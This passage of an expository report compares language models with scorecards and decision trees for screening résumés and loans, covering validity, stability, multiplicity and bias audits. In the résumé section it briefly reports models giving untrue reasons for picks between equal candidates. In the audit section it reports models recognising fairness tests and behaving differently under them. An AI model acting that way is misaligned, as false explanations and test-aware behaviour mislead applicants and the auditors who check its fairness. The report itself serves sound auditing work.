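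All the judges in these studies were people. A language model that scores applications also combines evidence without a fixed formula, but it might be more consistent than a person or weight the evidence better. Recent experiments partly test this with artificial résumés, which avoid the problem of missing outcomes because the researchers decide in advance who is better qualified.

### Choosing the better of two résumés

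*Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) used 186 real job advertisements. For each, a language model wrote a résumé that met exactly the required qualifications. It then either added one to three of the preferred qualifications to make a stronger version or removed one to three of the required ones to make a weaker version. Nine language models compared the versions in pairs and either picked a candidate or abstained. The paper defines validity as the share of pairs in which the model picks the better-qualified candidate, so an abstention counts as an error.

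These are results for seven of the models on résumés written by Claude Sonnet 4, which were slightly harder to tell apart than those written by Gemini 2.5 Pro:

| Model | One qualification apart | Two apart | Three apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87% | 97% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 83% | 93% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82% | 94% | 98% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 66% | 84% | 91% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 74% | 73% |
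| GPT-4o-mini | 50% | 74% | 86% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44% | 66% | 76% |

The best models were nearly perfect on pairs of candidates who differed by three qualifications, but missed more than one pair in ten when the candidates differed by only one. Castleman and colleagues expect such close comparisons to be common for competitive jobs, where many applicants have similar qualifications.

Most of the errors, however, were abstentions. They made up 93% of errors for the typical model and 90% for GPT-5, so GPT-5 probably picked the weaker candidate in only about 2% of the closest pairs. Wrong picks were much more common among Llama 3.1 8B's errors, at 65%. An employer could send the abstentions to a recruiter, though reviewing them would take time.

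Models had more trouble with soft skills, such as passion or curiosity, than with degrees (81% against 85%). They also did worse on real résumés, which the researchers took from an online forum, anonymised and altered in the same way. Validity fell by an average of nine percentage points, and for GPT-5 it fell from 94% to 87% on software engineering jobs. When two candidates were equally qualified, many models still picked one, sometimes giving an untrue reason such as better formatting. (Whether such picks favour one race or sex is a question for an audit.)

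This experiment tests how well a model reads résumés, not how well it predicts job performance. The better candidate always has everything the other has and something more, so any sensible weighting of qualifications picks the same candidate. Real applicants seldom compare this way. One may have a better degree and the other three more years of experience, and the employer has to decide which matters more. The lens model's "match" concerns this choice, so Castleman and colleagues' pairs can't measure it. The study also didn't test a checklist on the same résumés. Its newest models date from August 2025, so current models may make fewer reading errors.

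How an employer asks a model for a judgement also affects the answer. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, gave four language models 210 résumés for 14 jobs and asked for assessments in six formats, including pass or fail, a numerical score and a choice between two candidates. Numerical scores generally reflected differences in qualifications better than pass-or-fail decisions did. When the models chose between two candidates, their choices depended on which résumé came first. Castleman and colleagues randomised the order, which prevents it from favouring stronger or weaker candidates overall, but the order can still decide individual comparisons.

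### The same facts in different words

Applicants with the same qualifications write very different résumés. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) tested how much these differences affect screening by language models. They used a US government database of occupations to list the skills and tasks for 17 jobs, and created six candidates for each job, 102 in total. Two of the six were qualified, two borderline and two underqualified, and they differed in relevant skills, years of experience and achievements.

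Each candidate then had five résumés meant to state the same facts. The original used bullet points. One rewrite added redundant summaries, another turned the bullets into paragraphs, and a third had the polished style of AI-written prose. The last imitated the jumbled text software can produce when it extracts words from a formatted document. An automatic check rejected 5 of the 510 résumés for altering the facts.

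The models scored every résumé separately, so the order of candidates couldn't affect the result. The researchers then compared the scores for each pair of candidates:

decision = sign(score of candidate A − score of candidate B)

Validity here is the share of unequal pairs in which the stronger candidate scored higher. The flip rate is the share of decisions that changed when rewritten résumés replaced both candidates' originals.

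| System | Validity | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.1% | 29.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.4% | 41.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 61.1% | 31.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 55.5% | 37.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 55.1% | 28.5% |
| Keyword matching (BM25) | 48.8% | 4.0% |
| Keyword matching (TF-IDF) | 47.6% | 5.2% |

Even the best model changed nearly three decisions in ten when only the résumé's presentation changed. In the lens model's terms, this is poor consistency, the same fault that makes human experts less accurate than a formula. For Qwen, the only model with a published breakdown, jumbling the text changed 47% of decisions, adding AI-style polish 40%, putting the text into paragraphs 38% and adding redundant summaries 25%. An applicant's choice of template or writing tool could affect whether she gets an interview.

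The share of decisions that went from right to wrong must be lower than the 29.6% flip rate, but the published figures don't show by how much. A tie has a sign of zero, so a change from a tie to a slight preference counts as a flip, even though the model hasn't reversed its choice. About a fifth of the pairs were equally qualified candidates, so changing the choice between them does little harm to the employer. Some flips corrected an earlier mistake.

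Both forms of keyword matching, which score the overlap between a résumé's words and the job's requirements, were very stable because the rewrites kept many of the key phrases. But they were no better than chance at finding the stronger candidate. A low flip rate doesn't show that a system ranks applicants well, since ranking them alphabetically would give a flip rate of zero.

Chen and Xiao also ran a structured control, which looks a little like a scorecard. It searches each résumé for the exact skill and task phrases in the job's requirements, adds the years of experience, and combines them by a fixed rule. Its validity was 100% and its flip rate zero by construction, because the researchers had used the same kinds of evidence to make some candidates stronger than others, and the rewrites preserved that evidence. The control shows that the résumés contained enough information to rank the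 candidates correctly, so the language models' errors didn't come from missing facts. But real applicants describe the same skill in many different ways, and exact phrase matching would miss a lot of them.

All six language models were small open ones, with roughly 2 to 8 billion parameters. Llama 3.1 8B, the best of them, was among the weaker models in Castleman and colleagues' test, far behind GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The results also depended on the message format. Llama 3.1 8B's validity was only 62.2% until the researchers used the format its developer had trained it on, which also lowered its flip rate from 35.7% to 29.6%. The same correction doubled Gemma's validity but raised its flip rate. These results give employers good reason to test a model with rewritten résumés before using it, but they can't show how often a leading model of late 2026 would change its decision.

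### Scores and later job performance

Computer-generated scores can predict how well people do a job. Campion (2025), in *Can Legal and Professional Personnel Selection Principles be Met With Machine Learning*, reviews studies in which models scored applications, assessments and interviews. The scores' uncorrected correlations with job performance were about 0.20, similar to those of mental ability tests. One of the larger studies, *Psychometric Properties of Automated Video Interview Competency Assessments*, used real applicants and five organisations' own performance measures. Scores from recorded interviews had a correlation of 0.24 with performance.

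Developers had trained most of these models to score a particular kind of answer, so the results are weak evidence of how well a general-purpose language model scores résumés. The correlation of 0.24 also doesn't show that these models are worse than the human experts in Kuncel and colleagues' review, who averaged 0.28, because the experts judged different people for different jobs, often with the results of several days of tests and exercises.

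In *Automating Personality-Based Employment Interviews*, Sylvara, Wang and colleagues had a chatbot interview 130 students and 88 working adults about how they had behaved in situations at work. A language model then scored their personalities from the answers without any training examples, and its scores performed about as well as human ratings. Automated scores also helped to predict how often participants said they did helpful things beyond their formal duties, even after the researchers accounted for a personality questionnaire. But none of the participants had applied for a job, and they reported their own behaviour, so the results may partly reflect that people who describe themselves well in an interview also do so in a survey.

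Other work has no real outcomes. In *Beyond the Resumé*, Stuart, Kaneko and Baldwin (2026) built an interviewer from GPT-5 and tested it on simulated applicants, each a language model playing an assigned ability profile. The interviewer asks questions and, after each answer, updates its estimate of the applicant's abilities and gives a written reason that an employer can inspect. It identified the right profile, out of six, for 76.1% of applicants, compared with 16.7% from the résumé alone. The researchers paired every résumé with every profile, so the résumé gave no clue to the right one, and 16.7% is what guessing would achieve.

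No published study seems to have scored the same real applicants with both a language model and a structured scorecard, then compared the scores with later job performance. We therefore don't know whether a readable scorecard is less accurate than a language model. A scorecard is a reasonable default because there is evidence that formulas predict more accurately than human experts. An employer could also combine the two by having a language model find the qualifications in each résumé and using the scorecard to count them.

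Few employers hire enough people to settle the question with their own records. If an employer hired 100 people and found a correlation of 0.24 between score and performance, the 95% interval would run from about 0.05 to 0.42, so the score could be anywhere from almost useless to very good. Companies that screen applicants for many employers have far more hires to study. They could score each applicant with both a language model and a simple checklist, hide both scores from the supervisors who later rate performance, and ask the employers to hire some applicants whom the two methods rank differently.

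## How stable the rules and the scores are

An applicant who submits the same record twice should get the same answer both times, and the answer shouldn't depend on how she words her letter. The lender's rule shouldn't change much when it is refitted to similar loans, and it should still predict well a few years later. A fitted tree or scorecard always gives the same record the same answer and doesn't use the letter's wording, but refitting can change it a lot. A language model's scores can change for any of these reasons.

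### One loan that changes the tree

The lender's tree came from 100 past loans. Suppose 30 of those borrowers had low incomes, and 11 of the 30 defaulted. Splitting on income would lower the Gini impurity by less than splitting on debt-to-income, so the tree tests debt-to-income first. Now suppose one defaulter with low debt and a low income replaces a defaulter with high debt and an adequate income in the data.

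| Data | Test | Defaults in riskier group | Defaults among the rest | Fall in impurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original loans | High debt | 12 of 30 | 8 of 70 | 0.034 |
| Original loans | Low income | 11 of 30 | 9 of 70 | 0.024 |
| One loan replaced | High debt | 11 of 29 | 9 of 71 | 0.026 |
| One loan replaced | Low income | 12 of 31 | 8 of 69 | 0.031 |

The algorithm now chooses low income as the test, and because it searches again within each new group, the later tests can change too. The original tree gave the applicant with a 45% debt ratio and no missed payments a default risk of 25%. If her income is adequate and the new tree doesn't split that group further, she is placed with 69 borrowers, 8 of whom defaulted, and her estimated risk falls to 12% even though her record hasn't changed.

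The example is deliberately fragile. With 100,000 loans in the same proportions, replacing one couldn't reverse the order. But an investor with a few dozen past successes has the same problem, and overlapping inputs often produce near-ties.

Breiman (1996), in *Heuristics of Instability and Stabilization in Model Selection*, called a procedure unstable if a small change in the data can make large changes in the models it produces. His list of unstable procedures included CART and neural networks. It also included choosing the best few inputs for a linear regression, which is close to how a developer builds a short scorecard. Ridge regression, which keeps every input and shrinks the weights, was stable. He measured what instability costs as

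predictive loss = error of the chosen model − error of the best model available

In his simulations, the best model with only a few inputs often beat the best ridge model, but he couldn't reliably identify it from the data, so ridge came out ahead. Founder cards have the same weakness when there are few successes to learn from. With 15 successes, cards built on different parts of the data shared 51% of their questions when every question had an equal vote, and 13% when the weights were learned.

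A tree's predictions can also change when its tests stay the same, because chance affects the outcomes in each leaf. The applicant's original leaf held 20 loans, of which 5 defaulted, but there could easily have been 3 or 7 defaults, putting the predicted risk anywhere from 15% to 35%. *Decomposing Observational Multiplicity in Decision Trees* (2026) separates this noise in the leaves from the variation caused by changes in the tree's structure. It proves that the structural variation disappears as the amount of data grows, provided that the choice of tests stabilizes.

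### Measuring the change

One way to compare two trees is by the inputs they use. If A and B are the two sets of inputs, their Jaccard similarity is

overlap = inputs in both A and B / inputs in either A or B

Suppose the old tree tests debt and then missed payments, and the new one tests income and then missed payments. They share one of three inputs, so the overlap is 0.33. *Is Model Instability just Noise to be Tolerated* (2026) gives more weight to inputs tested near the top, because those affect more cases. If the top test counts 1 and the next counts 0.5, the weighted overlap is 0.5/(1 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.20.

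The other way is to count the people whose predictions change:

changed predictions = people who get different answers from the two trees / all people

Suppose the lender refuses everyone in the riskier group, and 15 borrowers in the changed data have both high debt and low income. Then 14 people have only high debt and 16 have only low income, so the two rules disagree about 30 of the 100. Each rule is right about 15 of those 30 and makes 27 errors overall, so the lender has no reason, based on error rate, to prefer one to the other.

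A method can choose its inputs consistently without making more stable predictions. *Beyond Point Prediction* (2026) builds a single tree to represent a whole random forest. This tree used almost exactly the same inputs from one part of the data to another, while ordinary trees varied much more. But its predictions were no more stable than those of the ordinary trees it was compared with.

Additive models can be fairly stable too. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) tests a model in which a small tree decides which curve to use for each input. Over five refits, each on 80% of the data, the whole tree stayed the same for 71% of 376 inputs. That figure includes inputs that never needed a tree, so it partly reflects how simple many of the effects were.

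### Choosing a stable tree

Bertsimas and Digalakis (2023), in *Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models*, look for a tree that will survive the arrival of new data. They treat each route from the top of a tree to a leaf as a set of ranges, so the order of the tests doesn't matter. For one numerical input, two routes differ by

(gap between lower limits + gap between upper limits) / (2 × the input's full range)

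If one route covers debt ratios from 40% to 100% and another covers 45% to 100%, on a scale from 0 to 100%, they differ by 5/200 = 0.025. The method adds these differences over all the inputs, plus a penalty if the routes end in different predictions. It then pairs the routes of the two trees to make the total difference as small as possible, adds a penalty for each unpaired route, and expresses the result as a percentage of the largest possible distance.

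To choose a tree, the researchers grow one large batch of trees on random samples from part of the data and another on random samples from all of it. They measure the average distance between each tree in the second batch and the trees in the first. They then discard any tree that another one beats on both stability and AUC, which leaves about five to choose from.

One example compared trees that predicted whether a type of cancer would return, trained first on half the data and then on all of it. The ordinary tree shrank from four levels to two and from five inputs to two, a distance of 11.21% between the two versions. The stable tree kept the same inputs and only one cut-off moved slightly, a distance of 0.18%. A doctor who had learned to use the first stable tree would have had little to relearn.

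Across six health datasets, choosing the most stable candidate instead of the most accurate reduced the average distance by 38% and lowered AUC from 0.80 to 0.76. This may overstate the loss, because the researchers appear to have picked the most accurate tree by its score on the same held-out cases they report. Against a tree chosen by ordinary cross-validation, the most stable tree had a higher average AUC on three of the six datasets. None of the data concerned loans or jobs, but a lender that now chooses trees by cross-validation might also gain stability with little or no loss of accuracy. The stable trees were also smaller, but they still averaged about 44 nodes, too many for most people to keep in mind.

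### Equally accurate models that disagree

Even if the data never change, a lender has to choose among models that are about equally accurate. Predictive multiplicity is disagreement about individual cases among such models. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, start from the most accurate model in a class, h₀, and its Rashomon set, S. They then define two measures for n people:

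ambiguity = (1/n) Σᵢ max over h in S of 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)]

discrepancy = max over h in S of (1/n) Σᵢ 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)]

The bracketed term is 1 if the two models disagree about person i and 0 if they agree. Ambiguity is the share of people for whom at least one competing model gives a different answer. Discrepancy is the largest share of answers that could change if the lender switched to one competing model.

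On the COMPAS data, a linear model only 1% less accurate than the best one gave a different prediction for more than 17% of people. Across all the competing models within that margin, the predictions for 44% of people depended on which model was chosen. A linear model with few inputs is readable, so readability doesn't prevent this problem.

When outcomes are noisy, equally good models can disagree about more people. If two models disagree about a yes/no outcome, one of them must be wrong, so the share of people they disagree about can't exceed the sum of their error rates. Two models that are each wrong about 2% of cases can disagree about at most 4%, while at 27%, the error rate in the loan example, the limit is 54%. Rudin argues that noisy outcomes make it easier to find a simple model as good as a complex one, but the noise also leaves more applicants whose result depends on which good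 model the lender happened to pick.

A refused applicant with high debt and an adequate income is one of these people. The lender can truthfully tell her that its rule refused her because her debt was too high. But an equally accurate rule would have approved her and refused someone else. This weakens the lender's claim that the evidence required the refusal, though the refusal may still have been correct, since she might default. Marx and colleagues argue that people in her position should be able to contest the result. Ambiguity can also differ between racial and ethnic groups. In *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022), ambiguity in predictions of rearrest was 98% for Hispanic people, 49% for white people and 39% for Black people.

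Fine-tuned language models have the same problem. Hamman, Dissanayake and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Prediction Consistency Under Fine-Tuning Multiplicity in Tabular LLMs*, fine-tuned a language model 40 times on each of several tables, changing only the random seed, the number that starts the random parts of training. These were the results on German Credit, a public set of loan records:

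| Training examples | Accuracy | Cases with conflicting predictions | Average disagreement between two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 71% | 18% | 6% |
| 128 | 71% | 17% | 6% |
| 512 | 72% | 23% | 7% |

The last column is the better guide for a lender that fine-tunes a model once and later repeats the process, because the chance of finding at least one conflict rises with the number of models compared. These figures can't be compared directly with the 44% for COMPAS, because Marx and colleagues searched systematically for any linear model that disagreed, while Hamman and colleagues compared only the 40 models they had trained. The accuracy is also poor. Because 70% of the borrowers in German Credit are good risks, approving everyone would be right 70% of the time.

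A model's confidence didn't guarantee a consistent answer. Hamman and colleagues therefore propose a check that needs only one fine-tuned model. It makes small random changes to the numbers that represent a case inside the model, then computes

local stability = average confidence nearby − average change in confidence

If the model is 90% confident about an applicant but averages 70% on nearby inputs, with an average change of 20 points, her local stability is only 0.50. Local stability predicted disagreement better than confidence did on most of the datasets, but the two did about equally well on German Credit with 128 examples, so a lender might gain little from it.

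### Scoring the same record twice

A setting called temperature controls how randomly a language model chooses each token. At temperature 0, the software always takes the most probable token, so users often expect the same input to produce the same output.

A language model doesn't always make the same decision when it is given the same text twice. Priest (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, had models decide whether consumers who complained about financial companies should get money, some other remedy or nothing. At temperature 0, GPT-4o-mini repeated its earlier decision on identical text 97.2% of the time. At that rate, a lender that ran 10,000 applications twice would see about 280 decisions change.

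The cause is in the arithmetic. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a summary on OpenAI's developer forum, gives an extreme example:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

A provider's servers process many customers' requests together in batches, whose size depends on how busy the servers are. Batch size affects how the software divides up its sums, and therefore the order of the additions. Willison (2025) quotes the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, which identified this changing load as the main reason output varies. The resulting differences in the sums are tiny, but when "approve" and "decline" are almost equally probable, they can change which one the model writes. In a longer answer, one changed token can lead to a different line of reasoning.

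A language model's scores for the same text can vary slightly from run to run. In *LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation* (2026), a model used 11,020 sets of comments from fans to predict how each fan had rated the experience. Over three runs, 80.9% of the scores were identical every time, and 99.9% of pairs were within one point. That is stable enough for tracking average satisfaction, but it might not be for judging an applicant one point above a cut-off.

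### Changing the wording

To see how much wording matters, Priest had two language models rewrite each complaint in 36 styles, which imitated writers of different ages, places, education levels and social backgrounds. The instructions were to keep every fact. This table shows results for 1,000 complaints, with the third row calculated from the first two:

| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
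| Versions awarded money | 8.6% | 11.4% |
| Pairs of versions with different money decisions | 3.8% | 6.3% |
| Chance that an award disappears in another style | 22% | 28% |
| Complaints whose 36 versions did not all agree | 14.6% | 22.9% |

The disagreement rate is only 3.8% partly because most complaints get no money in any style. Among versions that did get money, more than one in five would have lost it in another style. The two models judged different rewrites, so the table doesn't show that GPT-5-mini is less stable.

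Some of this disagreement would occur without any rewriting, because the models don't always give the same answer to the same text. Some rewrites also changed the facts. One checking model flagged changes that could affect the remedy in 3.3% of rewrites, and another flagged such changes in 11.7%. But when Priest excluded the suspect rewrites from a smaller sample, GPT-4o-mini's disagreement rate fell only slightly, from 5.0% to 4.7%.

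Loan decisions can change in the same way. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) shows a model's decisions on two versions of a $3,064 loan application from a dental hygienist with a credit score of 584. The model approved the version in flawless English, citing low debt and a stable profession. It rejected the version with the same finances but frequent grammatical errors, citing a credit score that was too low. Neither explanation mentions grammar. This is a single example, and the difference could partly reflect run-to-run variation.

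Résumés have the same problem. Chen and Xiao found that rewriting them reversed many small models' decisions. Roy and colleagues found no significant effect of surname overall, but GPT-OSS-120B gave two versions of a résumé that differed only in surname 55 and 78 out of 100. They had 80 named versions of each résumé, so they were likely to find some large gaps. Still, an average effect near zero can hide large differences for individuals.

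Roy and colleagues found that all four models favoured the résumé that came second. Each model picked the stronger candidate more often when that candidate's résumé came second, and two picked the stronger candidate less than half the time when it came first.

Results also vary with how the employer words the prompt. Castleman and colleagues reworded their résumé-comparison prompt by hand without changing its meaning. The share of pairs in which models picked the better candidate fell by 0.06 on average, while a separate validity measure rose by 0.07. Having a language model reword the prompt made little difference, so an employer that tests only machine-written variants may underestimate how much the wording matters.

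### New versions and ageing rules

Replacing the language model can change decisions even if the prompt stays the same. Roy and colleagues asked four models for a score out of 100 and a yes/no shortlisting decision, then found the cut-off score that best reproduced each model's yes/no decisions. It was 53 for MiniMax-M3, 56 for Nemotron-3-Ultra, and 73 for both DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-OSS-120B. A cut-off of 60 would therefore be stricter than MiniMax's own yes/no decisions and more lenient than DeepSeek's. An employer would need to set the cut-off again each time it changed models, using applicants whose qualifications it had already checked.

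Freezing the version avoids this for as long as the version is available. On 17 August 2026, *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) checked 15 models named in the study and found that 10 could no longer be queried. One of those 10, Gemma 3 12B, is open-weight, so a company that had downloaded it could still run it. A lender that needs to reproduce a decision years later would be safer with a model it stores itself, and a scorecard is easier to preserve because it fits on a page.

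A frozen rule can still go out of date. A recession may change which borrowers default, and a job title may come to mean something else. There seems to be little published evidence on how quickly credit or hiring rules lose accuracy, or on whether language models stay accurate longer. A language model doesn't need refitting to one lender's loans, but its training data also ends at a fixed date.

*When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) treats the timing as a cost to minimise:

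total cost = losses from the errors of the rule in use + cost of each refit

Suppose a refit costs $50,000 and a rule's annual losses rise by $35,000 with each year since its last refit. Refitting every year then costs $50,000 a year. Refitting every two years costs ($50,000 + $35,000)/2 = $42,500 a year, and every three years about $51,700, so two years is best. This leaves out the cost of changing the rule, which can be large if a refit reverses decisions or staff must learn a new tree. Bertsimas and Digalakis's method would reduce that cost.

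### How well the remedies work

A company that runs its own language model can make the arithmetic repeatable by fixing how the software divides up its sums. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that this slowed models by 34% on average, compared with 62% for Thinking Machines Lab's version. The slowdown matters little for loan decisions, which seldom have to be instant. But repeatable arithmetic only ensures that identical text gets an identical answer, so rewriting a complaint in a different style could still change whether it wins money.

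Averaging several scores reduces random variation. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends testing repeated runs even at temperature 0. One of its stopping rules is to continue until the 95% interval extends no more than 0.2 points either side of the average on a five-point scale. If single scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, this takes about 24 runs.

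Averaging repeated runs can't remove a wording effect that is the same in every run, so Priest also tried changing the wording. Rewriting every complaint in one plain style before the decision did not make individual decisions detectably more stable, probably because each rewrite is another wording. Rewriting in three styles and averaging the results reduced variation in GPT-4o-mini's scores by 18%. But when a majority vote across the three versions decided whether to award money, disagreement fell only from 4.1% to 3.6%, a change that could be due to chance, so a lender that measured only the scores would overestimate how much more stable its decisions had become.

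Rules run as code work better when the facts are already in columns. The founder rules that GPT-5.2 wrote for Mahesh and colleagues give the same record the same result on every run, and the style of a profile can't affect that result. Another request to the model might produce a different set of rules, but the company can choose one set and test it before applications arrive. If a language model first has to extract the facts from a letter, some instability returns, but it is easier to find because staff can see which answer changed.

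Breiman's standard remedy for unstable trees is to alter the data slightly many times, fit a model each time and average the predictions. Random forests use the same idea, but nobody can follow the resulting model. Edelhertz, Nguyen and McCormick (2026), in *Evaluating Ensemble Methods for Algorithmic Stability Under Data Perturbations*, show that averaging doesn't always help. They tested models that assign causes of death from interviews with relatives. Averaging over random subsets of the data made unstable methods much steadier, but it could make stable methods less so, because the choice of subsets adds randomness. Averaging over a Rashomon set worked for some unstable methods, but only if its members disagreed enough. A lender that replaced a stable scorecard with an averaged model could therefore lose both readability and stability.

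Edelhertz and colleagues also examine a method that returns more than one answer when a case is close, so that a small change in the data is less likely to reverse the result. If the method returns both approval and refusal, a lender can send the application to a loan officer. The lender could also keep its single readable tree, refit it on many samples of past loans, and use the refits only to find applicants whose result changes from one refit to another.

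## What an audit of each can find

An auditor can learn how a lender decides by reading its scorecard, without looking at any applications. With a language model, she can read the prompt, but she has to infer the rule by submitting test applications and comparing the scores. In both cases, she also needs records of real applicants to find out who applies and who later repays.

### Reading a ten-line scorecard

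Suppose a lender approves anyone who scores at least 10 of the 16 points on this invented scorecard:

| Line | Points |
|---|---|
| No missed payment in the past year | 3 |
| Debt-to-income ratio of 40% or less | 3 |
| Loan is less than a quarter of annual income | 2 |
| Postcode with a low default rate | 2 |
| Same job for two years | 1 |
| Same address for three years | 1 |
| Owns a home | 1 |
| Bank account open for five years | 1 |
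| Degree from a top-100 university | 1 |
| No other loan application in the past three months | 1 |

The ten yes/no lines allow only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sets of answers, so the auditor can calculate every possible decision in a spreadsheet. She can also count how often each line changes the decision. For each line, there are 512 ways to answer the other nine. The postcode line changes the decision in 127 of them (25%), and the university line in 61 (12%). Some sets of answers are much more common than others, so she would also rescore past applications, leaving out one line at a time, to see how many real people each line affects.

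Reading the card doesn't show whether staff apply it correctly. To check that, the auditor can recalculate a random sample of past decisions from the original documents. If all 100 decisions in a sample match, the true error rate is very probably below 3%.

### Proxies

No line on the card mentions race or sex, but some may act as proxies, meaning that they stand in for a protected trait. Postcode and university rank are obvious suspects. To measure how much they matter, the auditor compares how often each group earns the points, which requires data on applicants' groups that a lender may not hold. With invented figures for two groups, three of the lines might look like this:

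| Line | Group A earns it | Group B earns it | Gap in average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postcode | 60% | 25% | 0.70 |
| No missed payment | 80% | 74% | 0.18 |
| University | 30% | 20% | 0.10 |

Because the card adds up points, the gaps for all ten lines sum exactly to the difference between the groups' average scores. Here the postcode line contributes far more to that difference than the university line. The auditor can then refit the card without the postcode line and measure how much accuracy the lender would lose.

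Checking lines one at a time can still miss a problem. Take a simpler card that gives one point for a degree and one for living in the north of a city, and approves only people with both. Suppose 100 people from each group apply:

| Applicants | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Graduates in the north | 40 | 10 |
| Graduates in the south | 10 | 40 |
| Non-graduates in the north | 10 | 40 |
| Non-graduates in the south | 40 | 10 |

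A scorecard might give one point for having a degree and one for living in the north, and approve applicants who score two. If half of each group has a degree and half lives in the north, neither attribute looks like a proxy for group, and both groups average one point. But if 40% of group A and 10% of group B have both attributes, the card approves group A four times as often. Comparing approval rates would reveal this, as would training a small model to predict an applicant's group from the combined answers. Real combinations are rarely this extreme, but a lender with dozens of inputs has many of them to check.

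### Outcomes by group

To check whether a scorecard is accurate for two groups, the auditor compares default rates among borrowers with similar scores. Comparing approval rates isn't enough, because the groups may repay at different rates. If 5% of group A and 7% of group B default at the same score, the scorecard underestimates group B's risk. The auditor would need about 2,200 borrowers per group in that score range to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, and a small lender may not have that many.

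*Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) audited about 80,000 personal loans from a large US online lender. The lender's model didn't use race or sex, but it overestimated the risk of lending to women and underestimated the risk of lending to Black borrowers. As a result, loans to men and Black borrowers were less profitable, which suggests that they got relatively favourable prices. Adding race and sex to the model would correct the error, but then two people with the same finances could get different prices because of their race or sex.

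A scorecard can have the same fault, and nobody could find it by reading its lines. Outcome tests are also incomplete, because they leave out the people the lender rejected.

### Paired tests

With a language model, the auditor can make two copies of an application, change one attribute, such as the applicant's name, and send both to the model. This is a paired test. Pairs that get the same decision reveal nothing about which group the model favours, so the calculation uses only the others. If b pairs favour the White name and c favour the Black name, then

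gap in approval rates = (b − c) / all pairs

McNemar statistic = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

A statistic above 3.84 would arise by chance less than 5% of the time if the model favoured neither group. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) ran 24,024 such pairs on each of 14 models, using real job advertisements and invented candidates. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, chose only the White name in 953 pairs and only the Black name in 443. The gap is 2.12 percentage points and the statistic is about 186, so chance does not plausibly explain the gap.

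For an 80% chance of detecting a gap, the auditor needs roughly

pairs = 7.8 × share of pairs with different decisions / gap²

If 5% of pairs get different decisions, she needs about 1,000 pairs to detect a gap of two percentage points and about 16,000 to detect a gap of half a point. Running that many prompts is affordable, but writing good pairs takes work. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) notes that an employer would need dozens of matched résumés for each type of job and would have to repeat the test after each retraining of its model.

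The auditor learns nothing from running a name test on the ten-line card, which doesn't use names. The test also can't show whether a language model uses postcode as a proxy, because both copies of the record have the same postcode. To check that, she would have to vary the postcode separately and run the same outcome tests by group as for a scorecard.

### Conflicting results on race and sex

Gao and colleagues found gaps in both directions:

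| Model | Race gap, percentage points | Sex gap, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.12 in favour of White names | 1.92 in favour of men |
| Claude 3 Haiku | No clear gap | 5.80 in favour of women |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.04 in favour of Black names | 2.12 in favour of women |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.67 in favour of Black names | 0.18 in favour of women |
| GPT-5.4-mini | No clear gap | No clear gap |

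None of the 13 models released since 2024 significantly favoured White names. Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations, but only one of their models dates from 2023. Names can also change decisions more often than the average gap suggests. Llama 3.1 8B favoured Black names by 3.01 points overall, but it decided differently for the two names in 15% of pairs, and many of those decisions favoured the White name. Some of those differences may be run-to-run variation, which language models show even at temperature 0.

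In a later test, *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests about job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a clear difference after they corrected for the number of comparisons. Black applicants' job ratings were 0.047 points higher on a five-point scale, but this difference did not meet the corrected threshold. When models ranked several candidates at once, the first candidate listed gained 0.11 places, an effect roughly as large as, or larger than, any effect of race.

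Vohra and Ravikiran's test also shows how an audit can go wrong. When the candidates in a ranking were identical except for their names, the models always tied them, but they also tied candidates who differed only in a hobby. When asked afterwards what such a request was for, the models called it a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. Vohra and Ravikiran so disguised the test by giving candidates different qualifications and balancing the names across many rankings, after which the models volunteered that answer only 2% of the time. To check that this method could find bias, they planted disparities of known size in some rankings. The method measured a disparity of 0.50 places as 0.48, but couldn't reliably distinguish one of 0.10 from zero. The ranking test for loans was also too weak to rule out a penalty as large as one reported in earlier work.

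Mortgage tests conflict as well. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) reports that, in one experiment with a simple prompt, a model recommended different interest rates by race in 51% of cases. That figure counts any difference, however small, so it doesn't show how much either group lost. An interest rate can also change slightly when a yes/no decision would stay the same.

*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) found almost no gap in mortgage approvals by Gemma 3 12B, which approved 27.3% of applications with White names and 27.1% of the same applications with Black names. The decisions differed in 22 of 1,500 pairs, favouring the White name in 12 and the Black name in 10. By the formula above, a test of this size would probably have detected a gap of one percentage point but not a quarter of a point.

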